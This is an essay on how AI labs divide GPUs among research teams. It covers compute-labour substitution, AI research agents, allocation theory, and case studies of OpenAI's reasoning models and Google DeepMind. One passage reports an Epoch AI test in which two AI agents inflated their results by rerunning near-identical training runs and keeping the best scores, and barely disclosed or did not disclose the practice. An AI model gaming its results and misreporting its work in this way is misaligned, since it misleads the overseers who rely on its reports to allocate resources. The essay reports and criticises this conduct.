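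Both teams were following someone else, though. They knew that the problem had a solution and roughly what it looked like, so they could skip many of the experiments that hadn't worked. A lab can also train its models on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers, and it scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, not far below R1's 79.8%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 55.5%.

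Epoch AI guesses that training on a stronger model's answers lets a lab match broad frontier abilities with several times less compute, but doesn't make up for a tenfold gap. It doubts that labs with few GPUs invent new methods faster than their richer rivals. A shortage of GPUs may lead them to take more risks with efficient designs, but the richer labs can test more ideas and pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. The leading labs therefore have an advantage in both compute and people, so their success is weak evidence about which matters more.

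The same difference between following and discovering probably applies to teams inside a lab. A team adapting an existing method can reuse the flagship team's data, code and trained models, and may do well with few GPUs. A team working on a new way for models to learn has much less to reuse and has to run the failed experiments itself, so the same cut in GPUs is likely to hurt it more. A single elasticity for the whole lab would not show this difference between teams.

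### What AI agents change

AI agents add research labour much faster than labs can add chips. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months (cited in Cunningham et al.), so that share must have started at 1% or less. The models are also getting better at the work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that public models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimization tasks.

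It is harder to say how much labour this adds. Cunningham and colleagues cite surveys in which technical workers put their own productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic staff put theirs at roughly 4 times. Self-reports are hard to interpret, but suppose that agents multiply a lab's research labour by four while its compute stays the same. In the earlier example, output rises by a factor of 2.3 at s = 2 and 1.6 at s = 0.5. The value of one more GPU rises by a factor of 1.5 at s = 2 and 2.6 at s = 0.5. Agents therefore make GPUs scarcer relative to labour even if the two are good substitutes.

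Running the agents also takes GPUs away from experiments. At s = 2, a lab that moves half of its experiment GPUs to agents needs 67% more labour to keep its output the same. At s = 1 it needs twice the labour, and at s = 0.5 no amount of labour is enough. A lab that doesn't know its elasticity could easily give its agents too many GPUs.

These calculations treat an agent's work as equivalent to a person's, which it often isn't. OpenAI says its overall progress probably won't grow as fast as its output of code and experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks. The Rundown AI reports that, in OpenAI's data, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

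### Epoch AI's test of automated research

Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and had no internet access.

Epoch AI compared their results with those of SDPO, a method that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) had recently published and that neither model had seen. In ordinary reinforcement learning on code, a model gets one score for each attempt. SDPO also uses written feedback such as error messages, so the model can learn why an attempt failed.

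By a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from existing methods that Sol copied. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both agents also wasted GPU time and inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs when they got stuck and keeping the best scores. If a useless method's score typically varies by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck alone. Fable 5 mentioned its repeated runs only in passing, and Sol didn't mention its own. A lab that gave more GPUs to whichever agent reported the largest gain could therefore reward the one that repeated its runs most often. People have to check the results to prevent this, which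 uses up some of the labour the agents were meant to save.

Newer models did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that agents have trouble both coming up with research ideas and carrying them out.

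This was a test of one method, and the standard was high because SDPO worked well enough to publish, which many projects by human researchers don't. Agents did much better in Anthropic's April experiment on a safety problem, but other tests have found similar limits. Prime Intellect, an AI company, reported in August 2026 that none of its agents' runs produced a fundamentally new method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

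Agents seem to be replacing engineers' time faster than they replace good judgement about what to try. Prime Intellect found that models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results, so a model with better judgement gets more out of the same GPUs, as does a person. A researcher who used to have time for two experiments a week may now be able to run twenty, if she can get the GPUs. Leaders will then have more reason to move GPUs from average researchers to those whose ideas most often work.

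### The value of the last GPU

In theory, a lab should divide a fixed stock of GPUs so that the last GPU adds the same value in every team. If one more GPU would add more value in team A than the last one adds in team B, moving a GPU from B to A raises the total. A team should get none only if even its first GPU would add less than the last GPU adds in the other teams.

For example, if a lab has 1,000 GPUs, and team A produces value 3√K from K GPUs while team B produces √K, the best split is 900 for A and 100 for B, for a total value of 100. Giving everything to A, the better team, yields about 95, and equal shares yield about 89.

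Leaders can get this somewhat wrong without losing much. A leader who thinks A is only twice as productive as B will give A 800 GPUs and B 200, and the total will still be 99. Mistakes do far more damage when a project needs a minimum number of GPUs to produce anything. GPUs below that minimum add nothing, so leaders have to compare whole projects rather than small changes in allocation.

Even a rough comparison requires an estimate of how much one more GPU would add, and labs have little evidence for one. A team's past results show what all of its GPUs produced together. A very successful team may already have run its best experiments and have little use for more GPUs. Requests don't help much either. Ai2's researchers ask for two to three times as many GPUs as it has, but they lose little by asking.

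A randomised trial would measure the value directly, but it would need more teams than any lab has. At s = 1, giving a team 20% more GPUs raises its output by about 9.5%. If the standard deviation of output across teams is half the average, a lab would need about 430 teams with the extra GPUs and 430 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. By comparison, OpenAI's leaders were ranking about 300 projects in 2025. Results may also take years to prove useful, and by then the teams would be working on something else.

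Leaders also have to compare different kinds of value. One team might make ChatGPT slightly better, another might have a small chance of finding a new way to train models, and a third might reduce the risk of a serious accident. If returns grow with the square root of a team's GPUs, as in the example, a leader who doubles the value she places on safety results should give safety four times as many GPUs relative to the other teams. Two leaders who agree on the results of every experiment could therefore want very different splits.

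## Does allocation decide which research directions advance?

Many people who argue about compute believe that the way a lab's leaders divide its GPUs may change which technology it develops. Mark Chen presents OpenAI's reasoning models as the result of an unpopular bet that succeeded. David Luan blames Google Brain's credit market for Google's failure to build GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind after concluding that it gave post-training too little compute.

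Such stories are hard to test because leaders give GPUs to directions that already look promising. Suppose a lab's researchers propose 100 projects, 20 of them good. Good projects succeed half the time and bad ones 5% of the time, and extra GPUs make no difference to either. The leaders are decent judges, so the 30 projects they fund include 16 of the good ones. On average, 29% of the funded projects will succeed and only 8% of the others. Somebody who saw only these results would think that funding had almost quadrupled a project's chance of success.

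Comparing projects can also understate how much GPUs help. Leaders sometimes send GPUs to a project because it is in trouble, in which case the best-supplied projects may have the worst results even though the GPUs helped.

### Reasoning models at OpenAI

OpenAI's work on reasoning began small. Hunter Lightman joined the company in 2022 and worked on MathGen, a team that taught models to solve high school competition problems, according to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*. Chen dates the company's bet on reasoning to 2023 or earlier. The reasoning team grew from a dozen people to more than 300, according to a December 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast with Ashvin Nair, who worked on the first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 (Metz, 2024) and o3 in April 2025.

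Leaders gave this direction people and GPUs and it advanced, but most of those resources came after there was evidence for it. All Global News, which retold TechCrunch's article, reports that OpenAI's researchers had to show progress to get people and GPUs. Lightman said the company readily made o1 a priority once they had. As one sign of progress, Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI tracked its models' results in programming contests. The models went from the level of an average contestant to beating Chen himself and, a month or two later, Jakub Pachocki. Few research ideas produce a score that rises like that, and most labs would give GPUs to one that did.

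MathGen's first GPUs may have mattered more than its later ones, because it needed some to produce any evidence. Nobody seems to have published how many it had. If it needed only a few, OpenAI's most important decision may have been to let a small team do its work in 2022.

Chen is also praising his own judgement when he calls the bet unpopular, because OpenAI's credits for o1 list him and Pachocki among the project's leaders. Jerry Tworek, who led the project overall and later fell out with Pachocki over compute, also remembers that few people believed in it, according to Stellar Moments, but he benefits from the story too. Neither Chen nor Tworek seems to have listed the unpopular ideas that OpenAI backed in the same years and that failed. If there were twenty such failures, the lesson would be that a lab that funds many strange ideas is sometimes right, a weaker claim than Chen's.

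Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, but that it spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in a few months. Those labs may only have needed to see that it worked, or they may already have been close, in which case OpenAI's bet brought reasoning models forward by months rather than years. Antonoglou and his colleague Misha Laskin already believed in reinforcement learning when they left DeepMind in 2024, so people outside OpenAI had the idea too.

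McGrew also said that a new technique often has easy improvements left in compute, data and algorithms. A GPU may therefore produce more progress on a new technique than on an old one, and leaders who back a technique early will seem to have especially good judgment.

OpenAI's bet on reasoning may have held back its pretraining. Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI had spent the previous six months strengthening its pretraining and could now compete with Gemini 3. He didn't say that the company had neglected pretraining while it worked on reasoning. But according to Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis told its clients in July 2026 that OpenAI had "overcome their pre-training issues", so there had apparently been problems.

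### Reinforcement learning at DeepMind

Reinforcement learning helped make DeepMind famous, yet Antonoglou, a researcher there, thought the company might not pursue it. He told Bloomberg, in the article that Advisor Perspectives reprinted, that he had ample compute for AlphaGo, which learned Go partly by reinforcement learning. His complaint was about Gemini's post-training.

Later events partly support him. OpenAI released a reasoning model first, but by McGrew's account Google followed within months, and Gemini 3 briefly led the field in November 2025. If Google did give post-training too little compute, that seems to have delayed its work on reasoning models rather than ended it. Google hasn't published what share of its compute goes to post-training, so outsiders can't tell whether it used less than OpenAI did. It may have used as much and chosen worse experiments.

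Google could also have had a good reason to wait. A model that never succeeds at a task learns little from reinforcement learning. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries, while a model that solves it once in 20 has a 96% chance. A lab with a weak pretrained model may do better to improve that model first.

Departures make the case even harder to interpret. Google lost two people who believed in reinforcement learning when Antonoglou and Laskin left, and SemiAnalysis wrote in July 2026 that most of Gemini's best reinforcement learning researchers had recently gone. Researchers leave directions that get few GPUs, and those directions then do badly without them, so it is hard to separate the effect of the chips from that of the people. Antonoglou thinks both matter. He told Bloomberg that AI is a contest over who has the most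 compute and who can use it better.

### Agentic coding at Google

In July 2026, a DeepMind employee who had worked on model training told Axios that Google had been racing to defend its search business from ChatGPT and so hadn't prioritised agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. At the time, no Gemini model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

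In Axios' account, the employee talked about priorities and didn't mention GPUs. Google may have been short of attention or people. Other sources blamed poor morale, which some linked to Google's April deal with the Pentagon. Google denied that morale was hurting its models and said its AI staff were leaving at a lower rate than a year earlier.

Google was also working on coding. Kan and colleagues mention that it made a deal with the coding start-up Windsurf in July 2025 to build a platform for coding agents. Earlier in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had ranked first in agent-based coding in tests by Artificial Analysis, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Competitors may have improved faster after that, or the tests may not have measured what programmers wanted.

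Bloomberg reported that by May, Google was focusing on models that write code because competitors had shown that these could earn money. In August, Demis Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day. Dan Shipper, whose company Every sells AI subscriptions, wrote that Google had to catch up on coding, but that Hassabis considered other directions more important in the long term, such as world models, which learn to simulate an environment. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* quoted Shipper's post and noted that Google did not link the leadership change to model delays.

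Google's models then got much better at coding. In late October, Gemini 4 Carbon came second on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave Google's next model 59 points, about the same as Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, at roughly half the cost per task.

Coding therefore improved within about six months of becoming a priority. If Google had only moved GPUs from other research to coding, coding should have improved more than the model's other abilities. But Carbon was strongest in reasoning, knowledge and science, and still trailed in coding despite large gains. Such broad progress suggests that Google started from a better model, which would have helped with coding even without more GPUs.

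A comparison made in July would have been misleading in the opposite direction. Google was already focusing on coding but was still behind, and being behind was probably one reason for the focus.

### A forecast about Google

SemiAnalysis made a testable prediction about Google. On August 7, 2026, two days after Google announced the change of leaders at DeepMind, Kan and colleagues wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its odds of reaching the state of the art again "have dropped to zero". They had begun to doubt DeepMind some months earlier because of departures from its reinforcement-learning teams and poor compute allocation. They also blamed Google's sales of TPUs to competitors and its slow, timid culture. They put the odds that new leaders could turn the lab around at "basically zero".

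Less than eight weeks later, Artificial Analysis again placed Google among the top three labs in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). On October 28, Carbon took first place on the firm's main index with 59 points (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). It held first place for less than three weeks. By November 17, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The next day, Neon came third with 61 points.

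Carbon's lead was also narrow. Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced a new version of the index the day before, on which Opus 5.5 scored 58 points. Such rankings depend heavily on the choice of tests. Argon had tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 points on the old version but trailed it 50 to 57 on the new one. And Google had released Carbon only to selected users.

Still, Google also led on a very different measure, the site Arena, where people choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them. Its models Carbon and Argon took the top two places in the week to November 15, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. These votes depend on taste as well as ability, since Claude Opus 4.6 was in the top eight while the newer Opus 4.8 was 27th.

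SemiAnalysis accepted that Google had disproved its forecast of zero. "Clearly we were wrong," wrote Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They still think Gemini is well behind. On GDPx, their own benchmark of 206 hard tasks in fields such as chip design and finance, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Fable 5.2 scored 16.4% and Carbon scored 10.9%. SemiAnalysis has some reason to stress the part of its forecast that survives, but the gap is large even though safety filters lowered Astra's and Fable's scores by blocking some tasks.

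SemiAnalysis had also thought it likely that Meta and SpaceXAI would both overtake Google in model quality by the end of 2026. Neither had done so on Artificial Analysis' index by November 18.

The failed forecast is weaker evidence about allocation than it may seem. If a crippled lab had a 10% chance of such a recovery and a healthy one had a 50% chance, a reader who was 80% sure in August that poor allocation had crippled DeepMind should now be about 44% sure. That is a large drop, but it doesn't justify dismissing the idea.

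Gemini 4 was probably well into training when SemiAnalysis wrote, and the old leaders had probably allocated most of the chips used for it. Argon came out eight weeks after the change of leaders, while GPT-4.5's final training run alone probably took at least three months. Either the old leaders had allocated chips better than SemiAnalysis thought, or DeepMind could do well despite their mistakes. SemiAnalysis expects TPU deliveries to Anthropic to run until the end of 2027, so any harm to Gemini from those sales would mostly appear in later models.

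### What researchers choose to work on

Leaders can also influence research without approving or rejecting specific projects. Bloomberg reported that access to compute at Google DeepMind affects which projects researchers pursue, how fast they work, and which leaders they align themselves with. The researchers Andrew Dai described, who pick short-term questions that might help the next Gemini, are responding to this.

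Frequent reviews can produce the same preference even if the leaders have nothing against long projects. Suppose leaders review every project every two months, and a project with nothing to show yet has a 10% chance of losing its GPUs each time. A two-month project has a 90% chance of finishing. A two-year project faces 12 reviews, and its chance is

0.9^12 ≈ 0.28

or 28%. Researchers who can do this sum will avoid two-year projects unless the reward is very large. The leaders may then conclude that nobody has any good long-term ideas.

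When researchers join the leaders who have the most GPUs, a small early advantage can grow. In a simple model, two equally good directions start with one success each. Each new grant goes to one of them, with a probability equal to that direction's share of past successes, and produces another success. After many grants, a direction's share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. In one lab out of five, one direction will have more than 90% of the successes by luck alone, which will look to everyone there like strong evidence that it is better.

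Another lab would probably have different luck, so a direction that gets few GPUs in one lab can still advance in the field. If four labs chose independently in this way, the chance that a given direction got less than 10% in all of them would be 1 in 10,000. But real labs watch one another and, as Tworek complained, work on much the same technology, so the chance that they all neglect the same idea is much higher.

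Researchers also take ideas with them when they leave, as Antonoglou, Tworek and Dai did. They usually have fewer GPUs at first, so their ideas may advance more slowly or take a form that needs less compute. Dai said he looks for researchers who have experience with limited resources.

Somebody else has to be willing to pay for the idea, though. Investors can hope to make money from a model that understands images, and Dai expects to sell his to architects, carmakers and robotics companies. Research like the Superalignment team's has few such investors or customers, so when a lab cuts it, the field's total work on it may shrink more than it would for a commercial idea.

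### Evidence that could separate cause from selection

Labs could learn much more from records they probably already have. A useful record would list every GPU request, including refused ones, with the number requested, the number granted and how promising leaders thought the project was. A year or two later, someone who didn't know which projects had received the GPUs would judge the results. The lab could then compare projects that its leaders had rated equally but given different numbers of GPUs.

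That comparison would still be unfair if leaders knew something that their ratings left out. A better test compares projects just above and just below the cut-off for receiving GPUs. Suppose a lab ranks 300 projects and has enough GPUs for 200. Numbers 195 and 205 are probably about equally promising, so a later difference between projects like these is more likely to come from the GPUs. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity.

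If 20% of projects just above the cutoff for GPUs succeed and 10% of those just below it do, a lab would need about 200 on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten on each side at every ranking and a new ranking every six weeks, that would take more than two years, and longer if the same projects kept landing near the cutoff. The "backroom deals" that Chen described would also make the difference harder to detect, because some projects below the cutoff would get GPUs anyway.

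In a 2011 paper, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared applicants on either side of funding cut-offs at the US National Institutes of Health. They found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They attributed the small effect to rejected applicants finding money elsewhere. Researchers inside an AI lab have fewer alternatives because the same few people control most of the GPUs, so the effect there could be larger. But if a researcher leaves to pursue her idea at a start-up with outside money, a study of the lab's records would count her project as a failure even though the idea advanced elsewhere.

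Sudden changes in GPU allocation that have nothing to do with a project's promise would also help answer this question. OpenAI could check whether the projects that gained GPUs when it restricted work on Astra in August 2026 later did better than similar ones that didn't, although people still chose where the GPUs went. Google could similarly study the research it paused for a large training run in 2024. It would have to follow the researchers as well as the projects, since they may have answered some of the abandoned questions at another company.
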